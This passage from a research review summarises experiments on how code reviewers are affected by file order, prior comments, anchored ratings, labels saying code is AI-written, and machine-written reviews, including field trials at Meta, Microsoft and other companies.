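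That difference is weak evidence that reviewers missed more in the later files. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and they may carry more risk wherever the reviewer starts. The measure is also very broad, since it links more than half of all files to a later bug fix. The experiment is better evidence of cause, because the same file was first for some developers and last for others.

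The position effect doesn't depend on who wrote the code. An agent that spreads a change over many files could cause reviewers to miss more faults even if they trusted it no more than they trust a colleague.

### An earlier reviewer's comment

In most review tools, reviewers can see the comments others have already left. Spadini and colleagues expected these comments to narrow a reviewer's search. A comment about one kind of bug might help the reviewer find another of the same kind, but distract them from other kinds.

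To test whether an earlier review comment affects which bugs developers find, researchers prepared two code changes with three bugs each, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the 85 developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers asked everyone to look only for bugs and to ignore style and design, then recorded who found the other two bugs.

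| Subject of the comment | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null input | Same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null input | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Developers don't normally check whether a method's input could be null, because they expect the calling code to have done so. The comment reminded them of this possibility. They already look for corner cases, so a comment about one added little. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs.

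The first half of that conclusion is well supported and fits the effect of the security warnings, but the second half is less certain. Across both changes, developers found the bug of the other kind 63% of the time with a comment and 71% without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were small, and a drop that large would matter in practice. For the change with the null comment, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding the other bug ranges from about 90% lower with the comment to twice as high. The experiment therefore found no evidence of harm but does not rule it out.

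The same developers also took a psychological test. They watched words containing the letter T flash on a screen, then judged whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% overestimated T, as the researchers had expected of people who rely on what comes easily to mind. Showing this bias in a word test evidently doesn't mean that a comment will narrow a person's code review to the same extent.

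People's own reports were again unreliable. Half of the developers who found the second corner case after seeing a comment about the first said the comment had influenced them extremely, although it had not significantly raised the detection rate.

Some developers who missed a corner-case bug said that the tests had led them not to think of it, or that they had assumed the tests covered every corner case. The tests seem to have narrowed what these developers checked. But they gave these reasons afterwards, and every developer in the experiment saw the tests, so it can't show how many would have found the bug without the tests.

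Each developer saw at most one comment, and all the comments were correct. But a machine-written review can contain many comments, some of them wrong.

### Anchored ratings of code

Two further experiments tested anchoring directly with code. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, asked 43 software engineering students to work through three Java methods and rate how hard each was to understand, from 0 for very easy to 10 for very hard. The students also saw a score on the same scale beside the code, supposedly calculated by a tool. The score was made up, and one group saw a 4 beside every method while the other saw an 8.

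Added up over the three methods, the ratings averaged 15.40 out of 30 in the first group and 20.83 in the second. The difference of 1.29 standard deviations is large. The anchors add up to 12 and 24, so the anchoring index is:

```
(20.83 − 15.40) / (24 − 12) = 0.45
```

This is close to the index of just under 0.5 for the estate agents. It was reasonable to give the score some weight, as it is with a list price. The students had seen two introductory examples in which the score matched the difficulty of the code, and the instructor told anyone who asked that experts had developed it. No group rated the code without a score, so the experiment doesn't show how far each score moved people from their own opinion.

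Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, added such a group and made the anchor less prominent. Their 256 participants, of whom 206 were students and 50 professionals, read a description of the task before they saw any code. For some of them it mentioned that an "expert system" had rated the code 3 out of 10, for others that it had rated it 8, and for the rest it gave no rating. Each person then rated either an easy or a hard piece of code. These were the students' average ratings, where a higher number means harder to understand:

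| | Told 3 | Told nothing | Told 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy code | 2.56 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Hard code | 4.67 | 5.25 | 6.22 |

Overall, the description had a significant but modest influence, with a standardised coefficient of 0.165, compared with 0.418 for the actual difficulty of the code. For the hard code, the students' ratings give an anchoring index of 0.31. The easy code fits the pattern less well, because students given no anchor gave it the highest average rating. Professionals did not differ significantly from students, but there were few of them, and only two rated the easy code after reading that it had scored 8.

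Both anchors supposedly came from software, but nobody saw either number attributed to a person, so the results aren't evidence of automation bias.

More importantly, a shift in ratings does not show that reviewers missed faults. The second experiment could not measure missed faults, because its participants were told that the code had no bugs. The first came closer, because students had to work out both what 15 method calls would return and what they should return according to the documentation, knowing that the two might differ. A combined measure of their speed and accuracy averaged 0.37 in both groups. The false score changed how difficult the code seemed to the students but had no detectable effect on how well they understood it.

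Even this test left out an important part of a review, because the researchers chose the inputs and the students never had to think of a case to check. A reviewer who has to calculate the discount for level 2 will probably notice the error in `membershipLevel > 2`, but in an ordinary review the hard part is thinking to check level 2. An anchored rating could affect that step if reviewers read more quickly when code seems easy, but neither experiment tested this.

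An older experiment by Allen and Parsons (2006), cited in Wyrich and colleagues' paper on task descriptions, tested the effect of starting from finished code more directly. It compared developers who wrote database queries from scratch with developers who modified existing ones. Those who modified existing queries finished faster, but their answers were less accurate and they were more overconfident about them. Adapting code to a new purpose differs from reviewing someone else's change, but in this experiment starting from a ready-made query reduced accuracy without any AI involved.

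## Experiments that change who the code is said to come from

The developers in the experiments above had no reason to think that an AI had written the code. Experiments with origin labels test whether believing that an AI wrote the code changes a review. The groups review identical code, so differences between them can't come from its quality, but they can come from anything else that differs, such as extra text on the screen. Most of these experiments measured reading time, ratings or approvals, and few measured whether reviewers found faults.

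### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files of about 77 lines. The researchers had adapted the files from versions of open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and similar tools. They asked participants to imagine a company that let its staff generate code with an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled the result. For each of seven passages, sixteen participants saw the label and the other sixteen did not.

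The label was a highlighted comment above the passage. It named the tool, the time and the prompt. On the shop's delivery code, with invented details, it might look like this:

```
# AI-written code (CodeForgeAI), 3 October 2025, 09:15
# Prompt: "Write a delivery fee function, free from 50 euros"
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. People's eyes make short jumps when they read line by line and longer ones when they skim, so Khojah and colleagues used jump length as a measure of thoroughness.

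Participants looked longer at complex code when it was labelled. On one six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On a 25-line passage it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. On the shortest and simplest passages it made almost no difference. The 60% increase is the largest of the seven results and compares two groups of sixteen, so it is not typical.

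The length of the jumps hardly changed with the label (95% interval from about 7% shorter to about 10% longer). Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only spent more time on it. That conclusion may be too harsh, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace has checked it more than someone who reads it once. The researchers did not score the faults they had planted, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

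The researchers attribute the differences solely to what participants believed about the code's origin, but the labelled version also included a prompt and highlighting that the unlabelled version lacked. Some of the extra time may have come from these. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt. Some read it as documentation, while others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. In the example above, the prompt contains the rule that `total > 50` breaks, so a reviewer could find the fault by comparing the two, whatever they thought of AI.

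The average may also hide opposite reactions. Twenty participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria, and twelve said they had not. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for problems of style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager expected more logical errors from people than from AI and reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that this manager, too, spent longer on the labelled passages. A reviewer with these expectations could spend an extra 15 seconds on `delivery_fee` and suggest a better name for it without questioning the `>`.

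### Ratings of authors who use AI

A label can also change what reviewers think of the author. In an experiment reported by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) in *Research*, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

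The research took place at a large technology company that had installed its own coding assistant on every work computer and promoted it to all staff, but take-up remained low and uneven (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They rated the author 0.46 standard deviations lower, whereas reviewers who used AI rated the author only 0.02 lower. However, people chose whether to use AI, so the gap doesn't show that using it removes the prejudice. Those who already thought well of AI may have been the ones who adopted it.

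A reviewer may think less of a colleague for using AI but read the code no more closely, and still approve the colleague's mistake.

Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty would appear where nearly everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each piece came with a short description that ended with a statement that the author had or had not used AI to help generate the code. The page also gave the author's title, either Level 1, the most junior grade, or Principal, a senior one. The researchers randomly assigned both the AI statement and the title.

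The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings of the code or the author, or on the number of comments. Its estimated effect on ratings of competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The author's job title did affect ratings. Reviewers rated the same code 0.15 higher when it came from a Principal engineer, and rated that engineer's competence 0.18 higher. This effect did not depend on whether the author had used AI.

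On the same scale, the penalty that Acar and colleagues report would be about −0.28, well outside the interval. But the comparison assumes people noticed the label, and the researchers did not ask each participant whether they had. Some clearly did, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the AI label and 7 of 236 without it. Suppose the penalty was −0.28 among those who noticed and zero among everyone else. If fewer than about 46% noticed, the average penalty would be between −0.13 and zero, and the experiment could not rule it out.

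After each review, the researchers asked for the author's level, and only 48% of the answers were correct, even though the title appeared in a header beside the author's name and photo. Butler and colleagues think that many participants gave the level the code seemed to deserve, as one developer had done in a pilot. The answers did follow the ratings of the code more closely than the titles. But some participants may not have noticed the title, and the sentence about AI was less prominent. This difference also makes it hard to compare the effects of the two labels.

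Another possible reason for the lack of a penalty is that 98% of the participants used AI to write code. This would fit the results for AI users in the earlier experiment, but the Microsoft sample had only about ten non-users, too few for a comparison. The wording of the label may also matter, because it presented a person as the author and AI as that person's tool. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people lost trust in those who disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann also argue that people trust someone who discloses AI use less than they trust an AI that does the same task alone. Reactions to an AI-assisted colleague may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to a coding agent.

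Three of the four pieces of code came from experiments by Spadini and colleagues and contained two or four seeded faults each. Butler and colleagues could have used these faults to compare detection rates under the two labels, but they report only how many comments reviewers left, not which faults they identified. Partway through the study, they began to require at least one comment because some participants had left none, even on the faulty code.

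The effect of a developer's job title may not hold everywhere either. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches, or small code changes, some attributed to a senior developer who earned $100 an hour and others to a developer who earned $40. The students accepted 54% of the senior developer's patches and 57% of the other's, which was not a statistically significant difference. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used to judging people by rank. The student experiment was also much smaller and could easily have missed an effect of the size found at Microsoft.

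### Machine labels before AI assistants

Two experiments from 2020 used automated program repair, an older kind of machine author that generates fixes for bugs in existing code. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students reviewed 60 real pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Before each pull request, they saw a picture of its supposed author for five seconds. A third of the pictures showed a woman, a third a man and a third a computer. The students then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change, which averaged less than three lines. Two versions of the experiment paired the same pull requests with different supposed authors.

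| Supposed author | Pull requests accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people were 4% less likely to accept code attributed to a machine than code attributed to a person. The 4% is the difference in percentage points between the machine's acceptance rate and the average of the men's and women's rates, and most of it comes from the high acceptance of code attributed to women. The machine's rate was less than two points below the men's, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 570 decisions for each kind of author. The students also spent as long reviewing the machine's changes as the men's.

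The students' written comments afterwards were more negative. They made 23 remarks that the machine's changes were worse and 8 that they were better, although people had written all the changes. Butler and colleagues describe this as a bias against machines about three times as strong as the students' gender bias, but that figure is the ratio of negative to positive remarks about machines. The students hardly acknowledged a gender bias. They evidently believed that machine-written code was worse, yet they accepted code attributed to a machine about as often as code attributed to men.

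Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave reviewers more time and a real codebase to explore. Ten students each reviewed six patches to a charting program, with up to ten minutes per patch. The researchers randomly attributed three patches to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to a developer called David Gilbert. The students accepted 60% of the patches labeled as the machine's and 52% of those labeled as the human's. This difference is weak evidence that the label mattered, because the study included only 60 reviews.

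The students spent nearly six minutes on a patch under either label, but they looked more at the code when they thought a person had written the patch and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. Looking more at the tests could help or harm a review. A student who reads the shop's two tests closely may notice that neither checks a 50-euro order, while another may see that both pass and look no further. Passing tests are especially weak evidence that a repair tool's patch is correct, because these tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the underlying problem.

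The students also had mixed opinions, rating the human-labelled patches higher for readability and style but the machine-labelled ones higher for overall quality. They were also more willing to give a critical task to the machine. Bertram and colleagues cite earlier work by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept them. These results are among the few signs that a machine label can raise trust, and they come from people with little experience of reviewing code.

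### Labels and the number of faults found

Three of the label experiments recorded whether people got the answer right:

| Experiment | Labels compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Machine or human author | Correct answers | 65% and 60% |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Senior or junior author | Correct answers | 68% and 65% |
| Tang and colleagues | Copilot named or no author named | Bugs fixed | 58% and 45% |

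Only the last difference, from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), was statistically significant. It is the best evidence that knowing code was written by an AI can help reviewers. The researchers chose prompts that led GitHub Copilot, an AI code-suggestion tool, to make different kinds of mistakes, which produced three small Java projects with 12 bugs. They gave 28 people, mostly students, 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code. They told 14 of them that Copilot had written it and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Eleven of those not told said afterwards that they had not realised an AI was involved.

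The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and looked at the material for an average of 254 seconds per task, compared with 207 seconds in the other group. Unlike in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, looking longer was associated with better results.

Several other differences between the groups could explain the improvement. Everyone could use Copilot to make repairs, and the informed group seems to have used it nearly twice as often, although that difference was not significant at the 5% level. They may have fixed more bugs because they asked for more help. They also knew that the comments in the code were prompts, so they could see what Copilot had been asked to do. Tang and colleagues conclude that the informed group paid more attention to the prompts, but they support this with a higher ratio of time on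 code to time on comments, which as stated would mean the group spent relatively less time on the prompts.

Repairing a project is also easier to get right than reviewing a pull request in one respect, because participants knew they had something to repair and could run the program to see what went wrong. Some of the mistakes were also ones a person would be unlikely to make. In a zoo management program, for example, Copilot wrote a function that gave a lion feathers, which anyone can see is wrong without reading the instructions. The same function also gave the lion the wrong default conservation status, and the right one appeared only in the instructions. The informed group spent less time reading the instructions, 49 seconds per task compared with 67, though the comments in the code repeated much of their content.

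Yabesi and colleagues also varied how urgent each patch seemed. The students spent about 43 seconds longer on high-priority patches and rated those patches higher in quality. They gave correct answers for 70% of the high-priority patches and 63% of the low-priority ones, but the difference was not significant. A label of any kind can apparently make people spend longer on a patch without clearly improving their decisions.

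### When the code itself differs

Some comparisons of human and AI-written code do not keep the code the same, so they can't isolate the effect of beliefs about who wrote it. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, asked 21 students to program the game Minesweeper, sometimes with Copilot and sometimes with a human partner. Eye-tracking data from 15 of them showed that they looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot. With a partner, they averaged 696 milliseconds when they typed and 664 when the partner typed.

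Al Madi sees this as a possible sign of automation bias, and some students did accept suggestions with little or no inspection. But the students also produced more code with Copilot, about 19 lines compared with 11 or 15 in the same amount of time. With more code on the screen, they would have spent less time on each part even if they trusted Copilot no more than a partner. Talking with a human partner may also lead people to look at the code again. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in inspection was due to trust.

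GitHub's 2024 trial of Copilot involved 202 developers, and reviewers approved the Copilot-assisted code slightly more often. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show that reviewers trusted a machine, because Copilot may have helped developers write better code, or code that merely looked better.

The second possibility matters because AI-written code tends to look tidy. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, and some thought it better than code written by people. Reviewers also say they care about these qualities. The students in the brain scanner most often mentioned comment quality, whether the description matched the code, readability and what the code did. In the experiment by Yabesi and colleagues, the most common consideration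 was whether the code worked and passed its tests, but readability and clear comments together came up about as often.

In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers looked at a Java file more often and for longer after researchers worsened its readability, its organisation or the reputation of its source. Misplaced capital letters and badly placed declarations attracted the most attention. This suggests that a tidy file may get a quicker reading, but also that mess can distract reviewers from the logic. For example, a reviewer who stops at `Delivery_FEE` may not check the comparison two lines below.

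Tidy code may therefore win approval more easily than it should, but these studies don't establish this. A direct test would put the same fault in a tidy version and an untidy one and count the approvals. The tidy version might get fewer, because clear code makes a wrong condition easier to understand. AI-written code also isn't always tidier. Five programmers rated code from Al Madi's experiment on a scale from 0 to 4 without knowing its origin. The Copilot code averaged 2.1, and the code written with human partners averaged 2.1 or 2.4.

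### Why labels don't reveal blind trust

Experiments that change who the code is said to come from mostly find that reviewers are more suspicious of code labeled as machine-written or treat it much like code labeled as human-written. This is puzzling given the research on automated advice, in which students tested by Skitka followed most of the wrong recommendations and experienced radiologists accepted wrong ratings from an AI.

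Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not, whereas a label experiment shows everyone finished code and varies who is said to have written it. If the label makes no difference, reviewers trust machines no more than people, but they could still trust both too much.

The label also gives reviewers little reason to trust the AI. Participants had never heard of CodeForgeAI before the session, while the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A developer who has merged months of sound changes from one coding agent has much more reason to trust it than a participant who has just read the word "AI" in a comment. The Principal title at Microsoft may be a closer parallel, since it suggests a record of good work, and it did lead reviewers to judge identical code more favorably. An agent with a strong reputation might benefit in the same way, but none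 of these experiments tested one.

Reviewers' suspicion may also reflect the tools they knew. The version of Copilot that gave a lion feathers was much weaker than today's coding agents, and even the Microsoft engineers did their reviews in 2025. People who learned to distrust AI from mistakes like these may come to trust it more as the mistakes become rare. If they do, older experiments will overstate how suspicious reviewers are.

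Being in a study probably also makes people more careful. Participants in the study by Khojah and colleagues worked in a quiet room with an eye tracker and a researcher present, and had nothing else to do. People tend to become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do on an ordinary working day.

Even real suspicion of AI helps reviewers only to a limited extent. In the experiment with emissions figures, the people most wary of AI also rejected more correct answers. A label also directs suspicion only at the code that carries it, and the shop's refund routine would not have one. In all of these experiments, participants answered questions about the code they were shown, so the results provide little evidence about omission errors.

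## Experiments that give reviewers a machine-written review

An AI review tool directs reviewers to particular lines by commenting on them, which an origin label does not do. A reviewer who assumes the lines without comments are sound may make an omission error. On the shop's delivery code, for example, the tool might suggest a clearer name for `total` and not mention the comparison with 50. Tufano and colleagues ran the main experiment on how a machine's review affects what people find. The AI in their experiment reviewed the code but did not write it, so we have to infer how the results apply to AI-written code.

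### Three ways to start a review

The 29 participants had an average of 11.4 years' programming experience, and all but one were working as developers. They reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a to-do list or a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- **No aid:** participants wrote their review from scratch.
- **GPT-4 review:** participants started from a review by ChatGPT, which ran the GPT-4 model and had received a one-sentence request for a detailed code review.
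- **Complete review:** participants started from a review that listed every seeded fault. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it and told participants that it was automatic.

Participants who received a review could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. The results were:

| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults listed in the review provided | none provided | 42% (average) | 100% |
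| Seeded faults listed in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues in the review provided | none provided | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues the participant kept | none provided | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
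| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review listed 42% of the seeded faults on average. Participants who started from that review ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who started without one. Tufano and colleagues conclude that participants added hardly any seeded faults to GPT-4's list.

The GPT-4 group reported more issues in total, but many of the extra ones were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, though their ratings often differed. The ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded faults, 1.8 for other issues that unaided participants found, and 1.6 for other issues that GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including code in one program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

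Neither kind of review saved time, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code. Participants' confidence also hardly varied, although those with the complete review reported about twice as many of the seeded faults as the others. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much they missed.

### How much the reviewers stopped looking

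Subtracting the issues that participants kept from all those they reported gives the number they added themselves:

```
GPT-4 review:      11.8 − 7.1 = 4.7
complete review:    9.6 − 4.0 = 5.6
no aid:                         7.7
```

Participants with the GPT-4 review added 39% fewer issues than unaided participants found. This overstates how far their search narrowed, because they would have found some of the issues they kept from that review anyway. For example, a participant who would have noticed an outdated comment can't add it if the review already mentions it. If participants would have found 3.0 of the 7.1 kept issues themselves, that would account for the whole difference.

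By a rough estimate, receiving the complete review did not reduce the number of other issues participants found. The programs contained an average of four seeded faults, and unaided participants found about half of them. About 2 of their 7.7 issues were therefore seeded faults, which leaves 5.7 others. Participants with the complete review added 5.6 issues beyond those it listed.

The same check isn't possible for the GPT-4 review, because nobody knows how many of its comments participants would have made themselves. In real projects, the overlap seems to be small. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 179 pull requests and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points human reviewers had made. If the overlap had been that small here, participants would have added about 6.9 issues instead of 4.7, so the GPT-4 review would have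 led each of them to find about two fewer issues. But reviewers in real projects draw on project knowledge that a model may lack, so a person and a model probably notice more of the same things in a short, self-contained program.

Overlap also complicates the central comparison. Suppose there are 100 seeded faults, of which GPT-4 lists 42 and an unaided reviewer would find 50. If all 42 are among the 50, a reviewer who searches as hard with the list as without it will finish with 50, which matches the observed result. If the two sets are unrelated, the same reviewer should also find 29 of the 58 faults that GPT-4 missed, and finish with 71.

 

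The true figure is probably between 50 and 71, because faults that are easy for a model to find are often easy for a person too. A direct test would compare how well aided and unaided participants found only the faults that GPT-4 missed. Tufano and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Reviews that started from GPT-4's covered 371 distinct lines in total, 23% fewer than the 484 that unaided reviews covered. The average participant commented on about as many lines in every condition, but different participants more often commented on the same lines when they started from GPT-4's review. For example, three unaided reviews of a number-conversion program raised eight issues about places that only one of the three reviewers mentioned, compared with three such issues in three reviews that started from GPT-4's.

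Some of this overlap is automatic, since reviewers who keep the same machine comment mark the same line. It could still matter to a project that requires two approvals, because a second reviewer who starts from the same machine-written review as the first may add less than an independent one would.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of reporting a seeded fault were almost the same with the GPT-4 review as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to twice the unaided odds. For a fault that half of unaided reviewers find, that range corresponds to a detection rate between 33% and 66% with the GPT-4 review.

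No participant received the same review under a colleague's name, so the results don't show whether believing a machine had written it made a difference.

### One human comment and a full machine review

Spadini and colleagues found no clear evidence that a correct comment from an earlier human reviewer distracts the next reviewer. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the use of a machine-written review may not explain their different results.

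Spadini and colleagues showed people a single comment, whereas GPT-4's reviews raised an average of 8.8 issues. One comment can remind reviewers to look for a certain kind of bug, but a long list can make the review seem complete. The tasks also differed, because a developer who sees a colleague's comment still has to write a review, while Tufano and colleagues gave participants a draft to edit. People may feel less need to search when they already have something to submit.

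The results of the two experiments are also more similar than they first appear. The aided group did not find significantly fewer seeded faults than the unaided group in either experiment. The evidence of narrowing in the later experiment comes mainly from where people commented and how little they added.

### Better models

GPT-4's 42% is weak evidence of how well current tools perform. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a Claude model reviewed five short functions, each with one textbook boundary bug, such as an error in the century rule for leap years. It found all five bugs in every run.

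Detection varied much more for bugs that required domain knowledge, from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to interpolate rates. In all five runs, the AI instead flagged an assumption about sorting and reported that the implementation was correct. A person who started from that review might check the sorting and never consider the interpolation method. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also puts missed problems at the top of its list of difficulties with AI review comments.

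A better tool can reduce the number of missed faults even if people search less. Participants given the complete review reported nearly every seeded fault, far more than those who worked alone. But if reviewers follow the machine's comments, the faults they miss will tend to be those that depend on knowledge the machine lacks, which are the ones a project most needs a person to find.

OpenAI's experiments, which used AI-written code, had more favourable results. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, each caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that people using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people without it, and raised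 fewer imaginary problems than the model did alone.

Two differences may explain why assistance helped more here. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on many deliberately inserted mistakes, whereas Tufano and colleagues used a general chatbot. The unaided contractors were also a weaker comparison group, because they wrote short reviews and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the experiments show that a machine's review can improve a person's work, and that Tufano and colleagues' result for GPT-4 does not always hold.

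### Agreement with a machine's verdict

In a newer controlled study, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them professional developers, to accept or reject nine real changes to Python programs. Every change came with an AI recommendation, and the study varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw.

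| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 89% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus explanations attached to the code | 77% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Review comments raised agreement by 22 percentage points over a bare recommendation, the only significant difference in agreement. The drop to 77% may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. For instance, one participant noticed that the AI's reasoning contradicted its recommendation.

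The review comments averaged 320 words, which take about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. But participants who had them took no longer than those who saw only a recommendation, so they either skipped much of the review or spent less time on the code.

Only 3.4% of the reasons participants gave for their decisions mentioned the AI, and none of those came from people who saw only the recommendation. As with the estate agents and the list price, people's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced them.

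The study can't show whether the comments led anyone into error, because every AI recommendation matched the project's own decision, so more agreement always meant more correct answers. Persuasive comments might do as much harm when the AI is wrong, but testing that would require an experiment with wrong recommendations. An error in the random assignment also made some changes appear more often in one condition than another, which could explain part of the differences.

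### Trials at companies

Field trials show how people use these tools in their own jobs, but none of those below counted the faults that reviewers missed. The best-controlled trial measured how long reviews took. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a patch to resolve it. In a randomised trial in late 2024, showing these patches to reviewers increased the time changes spent in review by 5.5%. Engineers said they felt they had to check the patches before accepting a change. When Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, the slowdown was no longer detectable.

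Those reviewers evidently did not accept the machine's work unread. But unless the review gets longer, checking a patch leaves less time for the rest of the change, and the trial doesn't show whether the extra checking found anything.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared a review shown upfront with help given on request. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. An AI assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it responded only when the developer asked a question. The researchers included the on-request version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that machine comments draw attention away from other code.

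Most developers preferred the upfront review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to ask the AI questions when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control. One developer worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought the tool might reduce the number of missed issues from ten to two. The study recorded preferences and impressions, so it doesn't show which of them was right. The upfront review, though more popular, could also narrow developers' checking more, because a ready-made list saves them the effort of deciding where to look.

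At Beko, a maker of home appliances, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, counted comments before and after three projects adopted an AI reviewer. The tool left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. Human comments hardly changed overall, but the projects differed widely:

| | Human comments per pull request, before | After | Average time to close, before | After |
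|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.28 | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

In Project 2, human comments fell by 78% and pull requests closed in half the time, which suggests that reviewers left the work to the bot. One respondent in the company's survey warned that reviewers may assume the bot would have reported any other issue. But developers could also have fixed the problems the bot raised before a colleague looked, leaving less to comment on. The study had no comparison group, and human comments doubled in Project 1.

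A six-week trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft tested RevMate, an assistant that writes review comments. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 59 reviewers used it on 587 patches and assessed about 1,600 of its comments. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) reports that the comments reviewers accepted led to revisions as often as human comments did. This is evidence that reviewers can pick out useful suggestions, but it doesn't show what they overlooked while doing so.

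Opinions were more mixed in a smaller trial with older models. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine developers to use a review tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, and three complained that it focused on irrelevant areas.

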